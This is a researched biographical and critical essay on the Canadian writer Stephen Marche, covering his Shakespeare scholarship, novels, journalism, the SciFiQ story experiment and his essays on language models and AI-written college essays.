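# The career of Stephen Marche, novelist, essayist and writer on AI

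## Scholar, novelist and magazine writer

Stephen Marche is a Canadian novelist, essayist and journalist who lives in Toronto. He was born in Edmonton, Alberta, in 1976. He trained as a scholar of early modern English drama, the plays of Shakespeare and his contemporaries, and taught the subject before he left university work to write full-time. Since then he has published fiction, cultural criticism and a good deal of political journalism.

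Marche figures in debates about artificial intelligence because he has written about it and used it to write. According to *Stephen Marche*, his author page at the audio publisher Pushkin, he created his first algorithmically generated story in 2017, for Wired, and has covered AI for The New Yorker, The Atlantic and The New York Times. In 2023, after eighteen years of publishing books, he produced *Death of an Author*, a novella whose text came mostly from large language models. A large language model ("language model" for short) is a program that can write because it has been trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Marche's website describes the novella as the first AI-generated novel that The New York Times reviewed.

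### Training and teaching

Marche earned his first degree in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1997. Both the University of King's College and Dalhousie University count him as a graduate because King's, a small college affiliated with Dalhousie, awards arts degrees jointly with it. His subjects were English and contemporary studies, according to Dalhousie University's *The Shakespeare obsession* (2012). He then completed a doctorate in early modern drama at the University of Toronto in 2005. He chose Shakespeare because he believed Shakespeare would never bore him, according to New York Journal of Books' *Stephen Marche*.

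His scholarly articles from these years are about the dead. In *Mocking Dead Bones* (2003), Marche looked to the Reformation to explain an ambivalence in Shakespeare's *Richard III*. The critic Nicholas Brooke had argued in 1965 that the play holds two opposed scales of value, the historical and the tragic, and that neither overrides the other. Before the Reformation ended the practice, English Christians spent heavily on prayers for the souls of the dead, and the country had more than two thousand chantries, endowments that paid priests to say such prayers. Marche reasoned that history and tragedy both depend on how the living regard the dead, so critics should reread the play in light of that change.

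He also wrote about a related theme in John Webster's tragedy *The Duchess of Malfi*. He sorted Webster's references to the end of the world into the ironic and the sincere, compared them with religious writing of the time, and argued that the play's tragic force comes from its images of resurrection and of a judgement beyond words. *Lees and Moonshine*, a 2010 article in Renaissance Quarterly, cites Marche's work on *Richard III* in a footnote alongside Stephen Greenblatt, a prominent Shakespeare scholar.

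Marche taught Renaissance drama at the City College of New York, in Harlem, until 2007. Some biographies call him an alumnus of the college, apparently because of a misreading of a University of Toronto page that lists the first jobs its English PhD graduates found. He was fond of City College, and told Dalhousie University that some of his students were living in their cars while they attended his classes. He had already published two books of fiction when he resigned to write full-time. He said the only sad thing about leaving the job was giving up Shakespeare.

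### The fiction

*Raymond and Hannah* (2005) is a love story about a couple who meet in Toronto shortly before Hannah leaves to study in Jerusalem. Most of the book is about what happens to their brief, mainly physical affair when they have only email to keep it going. Marche tells the story in short passages with labels in the margin, a layout found in early printed books.

*Shining at the Bottom of the Sea* (2007) is a stranger book, and the one that bears most directly on his later experiments. It takes the form of an anthology of the national literature of Sanjania, an imaginary island country. Marche wrote all the stories, invented the writers credited with them, and supplied the editorial matter. Because those writers were invented, he had no single real writer to copy for each story. He instead imitated kinds of writing, from colonial popular prose to the modern literary short story,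 and made them look like stages in one country's history. Simon & Schuster lists the book as a novel, while others describe it as a collection of linked stories. Sixteen years later, Marche asked language models to do a similar job, producing prose in a style he specified.

He published *Love and the Mess We're In* (2012) with Gaspereau Press, a small Nova Scotia house known for fine printing. *The Hunger of the Wolf* (2015), a more commercial novel, follows several generations of the Wylies, a family that builds an enormous business fortune and whose men turn into wolves. Marche combines two rarely combined genres, the realistic saga about money and the werewolf tale, and uses the werewolves to comment on the appetite that drives the pursuit of wealth.

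### *How Shakespeare Changed Everything*

Marche's *How Shakespeare Changed Everything* (2011), the book that made most use of his training, begins with the claim that Shakespeare was the most influential person who ever lived. Each chapter covers a field in which Marche finds that influence. Publishers Weekly's review mentions the actor John Wilkes Booth, who borrowed from *Julius Caesar* when he murdered Abraham Lincoln, and Barack Obama, whom many Americans saw as a noble outsider on the model of Othello. Marche calls these effects "accidental byproducts of Shakespeare's power to move individuals", in a passage that New York Journal of Books quotes. In other words, the plays grip particular people with unusual force, and some of those people then do things that change the world for everybody else.

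His neatest example is the starling. In *Henry IV, Part 1*, the rebel Hotspur threatens to teach a starling to repeat the name "Mortimer" to a king who dreads hearing it. In 1890 a New Yorker named Eugene Schieffelin released starlings in Central Park because, in Marche's telling, he wanted America to have every bird that Shakespeare mentions. Starlings then spread across the continent, where they now number about 200 million. Marche (2011) discussed Hotspur's speech, which comes up on page 99 of the book, in *Stephen Marche's "How Shakespeare Changed Everything"*, a post for a books blog whose "Page 99 Test" has authors look at that page of their own work. In *Shards of the Bard*, a review for the National Post, Robert Cushman thought the starling story was Marche's clearest case of cause and effect.

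No evidence supports the link to Shakespeare. Fugate and Miller (2021), in *Shakespeare's Starlings*, traced the story through a century of retellings and showed how a fiction came to be accepted as fact. Schieffelin did release the birds, but according to the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Birds of Shakespeare* (2022), neither his own words nor any first-hand or second-hand account supports the motive that legend gives him. Marche's book came out ten years before this research, and reputable sources shared his mistake. As late as February 2022, the Folger Shakespeare Library (2022) interviewed him for its podcast and listed starlings among the legacies under discussion.

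The chapter on language is harder to excuse, because Marche credits Shakespeare with inventing more than 1,700 words, including "farmhouse", "eyeball" and "watchdog". Such figures come from the Oxford English Dictionary, whose first editors gave the earliest use they could find for each word and very often found it in Shakespeare. Merriam-Webster's *10 Words Shakespeare Never Invented* points out that the editors never said he had coined those words. Readers assumed he had because the dictionary listed no earlier use. But the dictionary's volunteers had searched printed books by eye, and they knew Shakespeare's work better than that of his obscure contemporaries. The Columbia scholar James Shapiro told The World's *Did William Shakespeare Really Invent All Those Words* (2013) that computers and digital databases had changed everything, because scholars can now search obscure books as easily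 as famous ones.

Holger Syme, a Shakespeare scholar at Toronto, checked 44 words that Marche attributes to Shakespeare and at first count found only 11 that Shakespeare might really have coined. According to Syme's post *Nice to Meet You Too Stephen Marche*, when he raised the point, Marche wrote to him to say that the book was popular history and that he had relied on two published authorities, one of them a Merriam-Webster title, and to ask whether Syme had legitimate grounds for doubt. When Syme replied that he disliked the book's exaggerations and was writing a long review, Marche called him "an irrelevant pedant". Syme answered Marche's defence by saying that popular history is still history and that anyone could have checked the words against the dictionary. A commenter on the post, for whom Marche had worked as a teaching assistant in 2001, recalled that he had been remarkably good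 at the job and had written his doctorate under the Toronto scholar "Sandy" Leggatt. She thought this made the errors worse, because he knew better.

Syme was right about the words. Searchable databases, one of the simplest uses of computing in literary study, had shown that a claim Marche took on trust from books was wrong. Ironically, Marche published an attack on the computational study of literature the next year.

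Cushman granted that Shakespeare may have given us the teenager, but he objected to the chapter that leads from Othello to Obama through Paul Robeson, the Black American actor and singer who played Othello to great acclaim. He argued that the civil rights movement had many other sources, and that if any canonical writer prepared the way for Obama, it was probably Harriet Beecher Stowe, who wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. He also pointed out that Marche misreads the play. Marche has Iago rouse the whole of Venice against Othello in the opening scene, but Iago rouses only Desdemona's father. Cushman's verdict was "rash generalizations balanced by elegant insights", which seems about right, and he quoted several of the insights with pleasure. The New York Journal of Books reviewer liked the book even more and thought it hardly mattered whether Marche could justify his title.

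In *Stephen Marche and Arthur Phillips on Shakespeare*, an email exchange with the novelist Arthur Phillips for The Paris Review, Marche said he had gone through the scholarship on Shakespeare's life and found that what we can reasonably know "amounts to nothing". He called this liberating. With Hemingway or Joyce, he tended to remember the life before the work, but with Shakespeare there was only the work. He described Shakespeare as a man who wrote for money and was "in no sense an innovator", and complained that people who look for the Catholic Shakespeare or the pot-smoking Shakespeare want to reduce him and avoid the mystery. Marche already believed that great writing does not need a visible author, which perhaps made him readier than most critics to ask how much of an author a text needs.

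### Esquire and the essays

Marche reached his largest audience in these years through the American men's magazine Esquire, where he wrote a monthly column called "A Thousand Words About Our Culture". It was a finalist for the American Society of Magazine Editors' 2011 National Magazine Award for commentary. The award honours work from the previous year, so the column must have been running in 2010. BookBrowse's *Stephen Marche*, a biography last updated in February 2015, says that he had written it for the past five years, which fits a start in about 2010 and suggests that it was still running in early 2015. It had probably ended by 2017 or soon after, because the biography that Simon & Schuster used once *The Unmade Bed* was out lists Esquire only as one of the magazines he had written for.

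In the column, Marche took something current in popular culture and worked out where it came from. eSpeakers' *Stephen Marche*, a speakers' agency page, quotes a description of this approach as tracing the "genealogy of mass culture", and a line from The Globe and Mail comparing the format to "Unabomber manifesto meets arcane cool". The agency's quotations are chosen to help sell a speaker, but they do convey the column's learned, quick and very confident manner. Marche liked to defend what his readers expected him to deplore, as in his January 2013 Esquire essay "In Praise of the New Narcissism". The same habits shaped his 2012 essays on technology.

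*The Unmade Bed* (2017), one of two later books that grew out of this sort of writing, is about relations between men and women when both work and raise children. Marche bases his argument on his own household as well as social research, and his wife, the magazine editor Sarah Fulford, comments on his account in footnotes. In November 2017, The New York Times published his essay "The Unexamined Brutality of the Male Libido", about why men need to engage with feminism and why they find it hard.

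*On Writing and Failure* (2023) is a short book about rejection. Marche sets his own rejections beside those of other writers, "from Ovid to Dostoyevsky and Baldwin", as a New York Times notice quoted on Abbey's page for the book puts it. He argues that failure is the normal condition of writing, not a stage that talented people pass through. Commercial success does not cure it, since a writer's best work may be the work that fails. His example, in a companion essay for The New York Times Book Review, is *Billy Budd*, which Herman Melville left unpublished at his death. Marche thinks a near-obsessive willingness to carry on is what marks out a real writer. The book contrasts oddly with *Death of an Author*, published the same year, because a language model can produce pages without perseverance.

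### Politics, Canada and the United States

Marche has written about politics for at least as long as he has written about AI, and some of his most prominent journalism in recent years is not about AI. In August 2015, two months before a federal election, The New York Times ran "The Closing of the Canadian Mind", his attack on the Conservative prime minister Stephen Harper, whom he linked with Rob Ford, the former Toronto mayor caught up in a crack cocaine scandal. As a critic of popular culture, he was well suited to write about the Trump years that followed. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Stephen Marche* page includes an essay on how reality television transformed politics, and Berggruen Institute's *Stephen Marche* lists another arguing that a Shakespearean tragedy closely resembles Trump's presidency.

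*The Next Civil War: Dispatches from the American Future* (2022) is Marche's longest work on this subject. He imagines a series of crises that could break up the United States, narrates them as if they were happening, and supports them with interviews and research on how political violence begins. The book is hard to test because the scenarios are fiction, although the reporting can be checked. Readers can easily mistake a vivid scenario for a probable one. Marche then wrote *The Last Election* (2023), a thriller about a third-party presidential campaign, with Andrew Yang, who had run for the Democratic nomination in 2020.

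Relations between Canada and the United States soured in 2025. That April, Marche published the essay "The America I Loved Is Gone" in The Guardian, and two weeks later he reported in The Atlantic that Canadians were seriously worried about war with their neighbour. On August 24, 2026, he returned to The New York Times with "America Came for Canada. We Said No." He blamed Donald Trump for the breakdown of trade talks between the two countries and for the growing trade war.

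## From critic of computational literary study to a story shaped by an algorithm

Marche published two sceptical essays about technology in 2012, one on social media and one on the use of computers to study literature. The second annoyed many scholars who used computers in their work. Three years later he asked an English professor and a computer scientist who studied literature with computers to help him write a story.

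Marche's essay on social media, *Is Facebook Making Us Lonely?* (2012), was the cover story of The Atlantic's May issue. It opens with Yvette Vickers, a former film actress who lay dead in Los Angeles for most of a year before a neighbour found her. Marche claimed that Americans had never been lonelier or more detached from one another. In *Facebook isn't making us lonely* (2012), which the Bangor Daily News carried that April, the New York University sociologist Eric Klinenberg replied that there was "zero evidence" for this. Marche had relied on a survey in which the share of Americans with nobody to confide in rose from 10 percent in 1985 to 25 percent in 2004. Klinenberg pointed out that the 2004 data appeared to be faulty and that Matthew Brashears, who had helped write the study, did not think the result reliable. Tufekci (2014), in *The Social Internet*, gave Marche's essay as an example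 of an idea that pundits liked far more than the research warranted.

Marche attributed loneliness to people themselves rather than to Facebook. Episcopal Café's *Is your Facebook status telling the truth about you?* quotes his line "We are doing it to ourselves". But this does not answer Klinenberg's main objection, which was that loneliness had not increased.

### "Literature Is Not Data"

In the autumn of 2012 the Los Angeles Review of Books published Marche's "Literature Is Not Data: Against Digital Humanities". Digital humanities is the use of computing to study literature, history and other humanities subjects. Its best-known approach to literature, which the Stanford scholar Franco Moretti had named "distant reading", looks for patterns across hundreds or thousands of books instead of interpreting a few closely.

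In much of the essay, Marche praised Google for scanning the world's books and scolded writers and professors for getting in the way. He also granted that counting words had taught scholars something about the history of language, but he objected to using such counts to answer literary questions. His example was a paper that compared the wording of books and concluded that recent writers knew the classics less well than their predecessors had. Marche asked what "classic" and "influence" could mean in such a study, and whether similar wording is the best sign that two authors are alike.

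He then made the general claim that literature is "the opposite of data", for several reasons:

- The record is incomplete. Somebody can write down every baseball statistic or every trade in a year, but much of literature has vanished, including some of Shakespeare's plays.
- Literary language means more than it states. Marche's favourite line of Shakespeare, about light thickening as crows fly to the wood in *Macbeth*, is close to nonsense as information.
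- Meaning depends on context. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a modern writer named Pierre Menard composes passages identical to parts of *Don Quixote*. When Cervantes calls history the mother of truth, he is paying a routine compliment. When Menard writes the same words, he is making a startling philosophical claim. The data are the same and the meanings are not.
- A computer treats all texts alike, so taste drops out, along with the history of how people have received a book. Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* becomes one more novel in a pile.

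Marche added that algorithms are "inherently fascistic", because they give people the comforting illusion that decisions come from outside human affairs. He ended with the line "Insight remains handmade."

The magazine soon printed *In Defense of Data*, a pair of replies by Syme and Selisker (2012). Holger Syme, who had already checked Marche's list of words that Shakespeare supposedly invented, found more mistakes. Marche, who had published an article on *Richard III*, wrote that the play exists in nine versions. Syme counted four, or thirteen including reprints.

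The argument from incompleteness held up worst. Syme answered that no data set is ever complete. Even baseball lacks detailed pitching data for its early players, and analysts of every kind are used to working around such gaps. Later research has weakened the argument further. Underwood, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Culture, Theory, Data*, mention computational models that estimate how many medieval books are missing from libraries.

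Syme agreed with Marche about the mystery of literary language, and said that the idea was neither new nor controversial. He complained that Marche wrote as if all literary scholarship were close reading. A good deal of it is history, and the literary scholar Scott Selisker listed questions digital humanists were asking that nobody can answer by studying a great line. He wanted to know, for example, why eighteenth-century novels had longer titles than nineteenth-century ones, and what we can learn from the many newspaper reprintings of one short story about how information travelled in the railway age. Syme also defended the loss of taste that Marche regretted, arguing that a history dictated by taste is "written by the winners".

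The Menard example is harder to answer. A program given only the words cannot tell Menard from Cervantes. But scholars can attach a date and an author to every text and compare how people used a word at different times. Underwood and colleagues cite work that traced the changing senses of "freedom" and "justice" in abolitionist newspapers, which is fairly close to what Borges's narrator does with "history".

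Selisker quoted another scholar, Natalia Cecire, who remarked that "almost nothing in the world IS data" and that the word names an abstraction people use to make some kinds of inquiry possible. In that sense a baseball game is not data either, so Marche's title is true but does not undermine the computational study of literature. Alang (2012), in *Literature is Not Data! But Data is a Way to Read*, likewise called the thesis "reasonable, almost tautological".

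Marche would have had a stronger case if he had questioned what the field had achieved. In *The Cambridge Companion to Literature in a Digital Age*, Hammond recounts how Moretti himself conceded in 2016 that digital literary study had produced "no great results". In 2019 the critic Nan Z. Da reran the code behind several prominent papers and concluded that the only solid findings were obvious ones. Defenders of the field found errors in her own statistics and said that she had examined only a narrow part of it. Underwood was one of those defenders, and by 2023 he and his colleagues saw little remaining doubt that computation can produce knowledge about culture. Results can settle a dispute about what the field has achieved, but Marche had made the stronger claim that the enterprise could not work in principle.

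### Rules for a perfect story

In 2013, Adam Hammond, the English professor who wrote that history, and Julian Brooke, a computer scientist, were at the University of Toronto and already studying the novel that Marche thought data would flatten. Hammond, Brooke and Hirst (2013), in *A Tale of Two Cultures*, thought traditional critics' fears had some basis, because critics prize ambiguity while computational linguists usually try to remove it. They had 160 students mark up short passages of *To the Lighthouse* in which Woolf blends the narrator's voice with a character's. Three or four students worked on each passage and agreed on slightly less than 70 percent of the words. When four students split evenly over whose voice a sentence was in, the researchers accepted both readings as valid.

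Marche approached Hammond and Brooke in the autumn of 2015 and asked for a set of rules that would let him write "the perfect science fiction story". He gave them 50 of his favourites, which they compared with about 1,000 other works of science fiction and about 3,000 works of other fiction (Hammond and Brooke, 2018, *SciFiQ and "Twinkle, Twinkle"*).

To identify the themes, they used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together across many texts. They cut the texts into chunks of 500 words, kept only the nouns, and set the program to find 400 topics. If "saddle", "hoof" and "stable" often appeared in the same chunks, for instance, the program would put them in one topic, but a person would have to decide what the words had in common and label the topic "horses".

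Hammond and Brooke then picked out the topics that were significantly more or less common in Marche's favourites than in both of the other collections. They used the usual threshold, counting a difference as significant if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. With 400 topics, chance alone would make about 20 look distinctive in a single comparison. Requiring a topic to differ from both collections would have removed some of these flukes, though probably not all.

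Hammond and Brooke wrote 14 thematic rules from the remaining topics. Topic 199 was easy to interpret and became rule 5: "Part of the action should unfold at night during an intense storm." Topic 33 set Marche's favourites apart more clearly than any other, but it was much harder to interpret. It became rule 6, which required a key scene in which several people flee a building at night in a fast vehicle made of metal and glass, with room for a bed. The topic was a list of nouns with no sequence of events, so the researchers must have supplied the scene's plot themselves.

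Two of the rules seemed to conflict. Rule 1 set the story on another planet, but rule 9 required a scene on a traditional Earth farm with a mother and father present. Marche puzzled over this for months before he found his premise, in which people on Earth look through elaborate machines at a distant planet. He later said he would never have thought of it himself and that the algorithm had practically handed him the blueprint.

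Judging by the rules, that account seems to give the algorithm too much credit. He remembered an instruction that the story take place on Earth, but rule 9 covered only one scene, and Hammond and Brooke had added a note that it was probably a flashback to the hero's childhood. Rule 3 already contained much of the premise, in a sentence written by a person, which said that the protagonists should be humans observing an alien civilisation "from a certain distance".

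### Half a standard deviation

For style, Hammond and Brooke built SciFiQ, a web tool into which Marche pasted his drafts. It scored them on 24 measures, among them average sentence length, adverbs per 100 words, abstractness, and the percentage of dialogue that female characters speak. A score turned green if it came within half a standard deviation of the mean for the 50 favourites:

|x − m| ≤ 0.5s

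Here x is the draft's score, m is the mean score of the 50 stories and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary. If the favourites averaged five adverbs per 100 words with a standard deviation of one, a draft with 4.5 to 5.5 would pass. Scores below the range appeared in purple and scores above it in red. Marche had to turn every score green except the one for length, which he left to his editor at the magazine Wired.

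The work was slow. To make the story more abstract, Marche changed "spade" to "implement" and "house" to "residence". Correcting the adverbs could make his paragraphs too long, and correcting the word length could spoil the score for concreteness. He compared the process to a Rubik's cube.

It was also an odd way to look for perfection. If the scores on a measure follow a bell curve, only about 38 percent of stories fall within half a standard deviation of the mean. Very few of Marche's 50 favourites, and quite possibly none, could have passed on every measure. SciFiQ steered him towards the average of these stories, though he probably loved them partly for what made each one unusual.

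Wired published "Twinkle Twinkle" unedited in December 2017, with footnotes by Marche. It also asked for the opinions of Deborah Treisman, fiction editor of The New Yorker, and Andy Ward, editor-in-chief of Random House. Hammond and Brooke report that the complaint was a lack of "humanity", and that Ward's main objection was that the story "doesn't sound human". According to Wired, the editors did not know who or what had written it. Hammond and Brooke doubt this, because people rarely say that a story doesn't sound human unless they know a computer was involved. If Ward did know, his objection is poor evidence about the prose.

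Hammond and Brooke also disliked how Marche and Wired presented the project. Marche described SciFiQ as a system that would "optimize" his prose and make him better at his job, and he and his editors regarded the rules as objective. Hammond and Brooke saw the project as a playful disruption of the usual way of writing, and one that relied on people to interpret the statistics at every step. They had not shown Marche the word clouds, which displayed each topic's most common words, or explained in detail how they arrived at the rules. They say they withheld this to preserve "the aura of computational objectivity that he craved".

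SciFiQ did not write any of the story's sentences, so Pushkin's phrase "algorithmically generated" is misleading. *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (Marche 2023) is also misleading, though less so, because it dates Marche's use of artificial intelligence to write short stories from this one.

### What Marche concluded

Marche looked back on the experiment in a June 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, *I used an algorithm to help me write a story*. He thought it had succeeded. "Twinkle Twinkle" was recognisably science fiction and contained an idea that was new to him. "The style was the computer's, not mine," he wrote, although he had chosen every word and the targets were averages of 50 stories by other people.

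The article introduced a second story, "Krishna and Arjuna", for which he changed the method. This time the corpus was, he said, "every great robot story ever written", many of which he had not read. In 2012 he had insisted that nobody could know even most of literature. He treated the stylistic scores as advice and refused to add adverbs because he thought classic science fiction has too many. He also worked from the word clouds himself, pinning them to his office walls, but for months he could make nothing of them. Then it occurred to him that a machine might make meaning through these bursts of half-connected words, which gave him his main character, a robot struggling to make sense.

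Marche now thought that help with style was the least interesting thing an algorithm could offer a writer. He was more excited that it could help a writer find where new ideas for a story might lie. He called this "creativity as interpretation, or interpretation as creativity", which is much nearer to Hammond and Brooke's view than to the talk of optimising in Wired. He also wrote that literature, unlike chess or Go, has no correct solution.

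In May 2023 Marche told Joanna Penn, who hosts a podcast for writers, that his AI writing began with the 2012 essay, because while criticising digital humanities he came across work that fascinated him. He had learned a little R, a programming language for statistics, though he compared his skill to plunking out "Mary Had a Little Lamb" on the piano. He said of the essay's argument, "I don't think I changed that critique at all."

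He is partly right. Marche argued in the essay that insight is handmade, and in both stories people turned the lists of nouns into scenes and Marche found the premises. But he also argued that nobody can meaningfully treat literature as data. If that were true, counting the nouns in 50 stories could hardly have led him to an idea he would never have had alone. His warning that algorithms offer a comforting illusion of something outside human affairs also fits his own conduct rather well, since he went to Hammond and Brooke for rules and wanted to believe that no person had made them up. Marche still thinks a computer cannot do a reader's interpreting, but he seems to have given up, without ever quite saying so, the belief that it has nothing to offer a writer.

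## His essays on language models

Marche's two algorithmic stories relied on programs that counted words, but by 2021 he was using programs that generated text. The one that impressed him was Sudowrite, which could continue, expand, shorten or restyle any passage a user pasted in. It ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced the year before. Marche told Penn that his "aha moment" came when he asked Sudowrite to finish "Kubla Khan", which Samuel Taylor Coleridge published as a fragment, and got "a completely believable conclusion". He expected people to use such programs to complete the unfinished novels of Jane Austen and P. G. Wodehouse, whose styles have clear limits.

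"Kubla Khan" was an easy test to pass because nobody knows how Coleridge would have ended it. The new lines only had to sound like him, and Marche was the only judge. He was qualified to judge, though, and he ran the same experiment with Kafka, Shakespeare and several Romantic poets. Often he could not tell the program's lines from the author's. He described his reaction in a September 2022 essay for The Atlantic, part of which appears in Radical Ventures' *Of God and Machines*. At first he was delighted. Then he felt deflated, because he had spent years learning to recognise and mimic literary styles, and "now a computer could do all that, instantly and much better."

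Marche wrote about the program Sudowrite for The New Yorker. An essay in The Millions quotes his 2021 prediction in The New Yorker that the effect of such programs would be "vertiginous" and that any field that uses language "is about to be transformed". He told Penn that he had "a great deal of trouble" selling articles about AI until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although The New Yorker, The New York Times and The Atlantic had all published him on the subject by then.

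### Shakespeare in three numbers

In November 2021 The New York Times published Marche's essay *The Algorithm That Could Take Us Inside Shakespeare's Mind*. It begins with his doctoral studies, when his supervisor told him to read every tragedy written in English up to 1623, about 300 plays. He read two a day for most of a year. He found most of them terrible, but when he went back to Shakespeare he felt he could recognise the man's presence on the page. He wondered whether a language model could do something similar.

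Cohere, a Canadian AI company, gave Marche access to its language models. One of the company's founders had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, which predicts each word from its relation to the other words in a passage. Marche tuned one of Cohere's models on Shakespeare's complete works. Such models normally use probabilities to generate text, but he reasoned that scholars would find it more useful to have the model calculate how probable a given passage is.

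He tried this on the "To be, or not to be" speech, which survives in three early printings of *Hamlet*. Marche did not print a formula, but the size of his numbers fits an average of logarithms:

score = (1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here n is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the passage, and each p is the probability the model assigns to one of them given the ones before it. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a score closer to zero means a more likely passage. The last column below converts his scores into a typical probability per word, assuming natural logarithms.

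| Printing of *Hamlet* | Marche's score | Typical probability per word |
|---|---|---|
| First Quarto, 1603 | −3.68 | 2.5% |
| Second Quarto, 1604–05 | −3.18 | 4.2% |
| Folio, 1623 | −3.48 | 3.1% |

The order looks sensible, with the First Quarto, in which Hamlet says "To be, or not to be, ay there's the point", in last place. The Second Quarto has "the proud man's contumely" and the Folio has "the poor man's". Marche thought it was common sense that the model ranked the Second Quarto higher, because contumely means insolence and proud people are insolent. However, each score covers a whole passage, so it cannot show that the word "proud" made the difference.

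The training is a more serious problem. If the complete works included *Hamlet*, the model had already been trained on some version of the speech and would naturally rate that version as likelier. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst explained, in a post on the blog of Radical Ventures, an investor in the company, that Marche had started with Cohere's largest general model and tuned it on text he was certain Shakespeare wrote. The general model's training data probably already contained the famous wording many times. Frosst first wrote that Marche had been able to "confirm" the popular wording as the likeliest to be Shakespeare's, then correctly qualified this in the next sentence by saying that it was at least the version the model rated most likely.

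Editors of old texts also have a reason to distrust likelihood. When two versions differ, they often prefer the harder reading, because copyists and printers more often replace a strange word with a familiar one than the reverse. The Folio's "dispriz'd love" is stranger than the Second Quarto's "despised love", and a model that favors the expected word will nearly always choose "despised". Marche wrote that "the best bet is not always the winning one". He called his own use of the technology crude and allowed that Shakespeare might have meant "poor man's" after all.

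He was less careful in "Of God and Machines". He woke one night with the thought that Sudowrite had never used an anachronistic word, got up to check some of its output against "a few cursory etymologies", and concluded that GPT-3's vocabulary never strayed from the period of the poem it was continuing. He called this a skill no living scholar has mastered. It is partly explained by the training data, because a model trained on a great deal of Romantic poetry will tend to continue such poetry with words that occur in it. The rule also did not hold for the Cohere model he used as an artificial Shakespeare. Asked to continue a description of Donald Trump's hair, it produced an "undone chignon", which Marche admired as the perfect word, and a "wig". He did not notice that both words were anachronistic. English speakers adopted "chignon" in the eighteenth century, and Shakespeare wrote "periwig".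 The modern description that Marche typed in may have encouraged both words.

### A new medium

In 2022 Marche published an essay in Literary Hub to go with "Autotuned Love Story", a short piece he had made with Cohere and Sudowrite. He compared the state of AI art to that of film in 1896, when the Lumière brothers showed a train arriving at La Ciotat. He acknowledged that the story of the audience leaping out of the way is untrue, but he thought it reflected a real shock at something powerful that nobody yet knew how to use. The Lumières made about 1,400 such films, each about a minute long, and nobody foresaw that *Citizen Kane* might follow. Marche considered creative AI, his term for AI used to make art, "an entirely new artistic medium" that had not yet produced a work comparable to *Citizen Kane*.

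He proposed that artists should not use AI to make what people could make without it, and that showing off the technology cannot be the point of the work. A good piece should let its audience forget about AI. He also thought the medium went against identity, the value contemporary art prizes most, because a model recombines other people's voices and has none of its own.

For literature, the two principles are hard to satisfy together. If readers forget that a machine helped write a page of prose, the page looks very much like one a person could have written. Marche partly recognised this difficulty, admitting that only the writer feels the strange sensation of working with a model, while readers "see only the results, the words on the page". Early film audiences saw something no stage could show them, so the comparison with film works better for his other examples, in which the audience deals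 with the model directly. These include text adventures generated during play and Project December, a program that lets people converse with simulations of the dead. In 2023 he told Penn that writers who used AI for novels and stories, himself included, were still cannibalising older forms. He said print had existed for almost 200 years before anyone used it for a continuous narrative voice.

Marche ends the essay by predicting that whatever forms creative AI took would "almost immediately" become ways to manipulate mass audiences, as happened when Lenin made film the main propaganda tool of the Soviet state. The parallel is loose, since by his own account film took a few decades to be used this way. He had also described propagandists using bots before artists showed them how. In *The Imitation of Consciousness*, a 2021 essay for Literary Hub, he wrote that crude bots were already highly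 effective and pointed to the American election of 2016.

### "The College Essay Is Dead"

The Atlantic published Marche's *The College Essay Is Dead* (2022) six days after ChatGPT's release. He opens with a paragraph about "learning styles" and asks what grade it deserves. The paragraph came from an essay that Mike Sharples, a professor in Britain, had generated with GPT-3 because he wanted teachers to rethink how they assess students. Sharples considered the full essay graduate-level work. Marche leaned towards a B+ for the paragraph and commented that it "reads like filler, but so do most student essays."

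Others gave AI lower grades than Marche did. In July of that year, Inframethodology (2022), a writing teacher's blog at Copenhagen Business School, reported that AI was getting "mainly Cs" even with the teacher's coaching, but acknowledged that a few more years of training might change this. Marche was also grading a single paragraph, which does not have to sustain an argument.

Colm O'Shea, who teaches writing at New York University, was less troubled by the grade than by Marche's resignation about it. O'Shea (2023), in *Thank you ChatGPT for exposing the banality of undergraduate essays*, said that Marche's article had caused much discussion in his department and that the line about filler worried him deeply. He agreed that much academic prose is glib and bloodless, and blamed an education system that rewards students for reaching the expected answer and leads them to look for a template.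 Montaigne invented the essay in the sixteenth century as a way of finding out what one thought, and O'Shea wanted smaller classes in which students could write like that and defend their ideas aloud. He argued that if most student essays are filler, teachers should stop asking for it. This is a good answer to Marche's resigned attitude, although small classes cost money and a reader who commented on the article doubted that most students, or most professors, could write that originally.

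Most of Marche's article is about the gap between literary people and scientists. In the 1950s the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow described them as two cultures that no longer understood each other, and Marche thought the gap had since widened. He put Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, who had told an interviewer that he would never read a book, on one side, along with Elon Musk, who was struggling with the concept of parody on Twitter. On the other side he put humanities professors who had spent decades undermining their own subjects while students left. The number of English majors had nearly halved since the 1990s, and history enrolments had fallen by 45 percent since 2007.

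He argued that language models would force engineers and humanists together. Engineers would need philosophy of language, history and ethics to decide how people should use chatbots. Humanists would need to understand the models because the models could help establish who wrote disputed works, fill gaps in damaged texts and show how a style works. He reasoned that if a machine can write like Coleridge, people must be able to learn something from it about how Coleridge wrote. That inference is too confident, given that three months earlier he had written in the same magazine that the way GPT-3 did such things was "utterly opaque".

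The anecdotes about billionaires are entertaining but prove little, since nobody can say that reading would have saved FTX. Marche had made the case better in *The Imitation of Consciousness*, where he imagined a team designing a bot called "The Friend". Designers of a bot begin by stating its purpose, so this team would have to say what a friend is for. In Plato's *Lysis*, Socrates asks what friendship is and gives up without an answer. A programmer who had read it would at least know that specifying the bot's purpose was the hard part.

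Drawing on his time as a Shakespeare professor, Marche also predicted that academia would take ten years to face the new reality: two for students to work out the technology, three more for professors to realise that students were using it, and another five for administrators to decide "what, if anything, to do about it".

Marche's schedule was partly a joke about universities, but its early stages went much faster than he expected. Some students had started before he wrote. His article mentions one in New Zealand who confessed in May 2022 to using AI for papers and pointed out that the university's rules banned only getting "somebody else" to do the work. Marche's schedule had professors catching on by the end of 2027, but O'Shea's colleagues were discussing the problem by February 2023. Administrators also acted early. In July 2023 the Russell Group, which represents 24 British research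 universities, published shared principles on generative AI in education.

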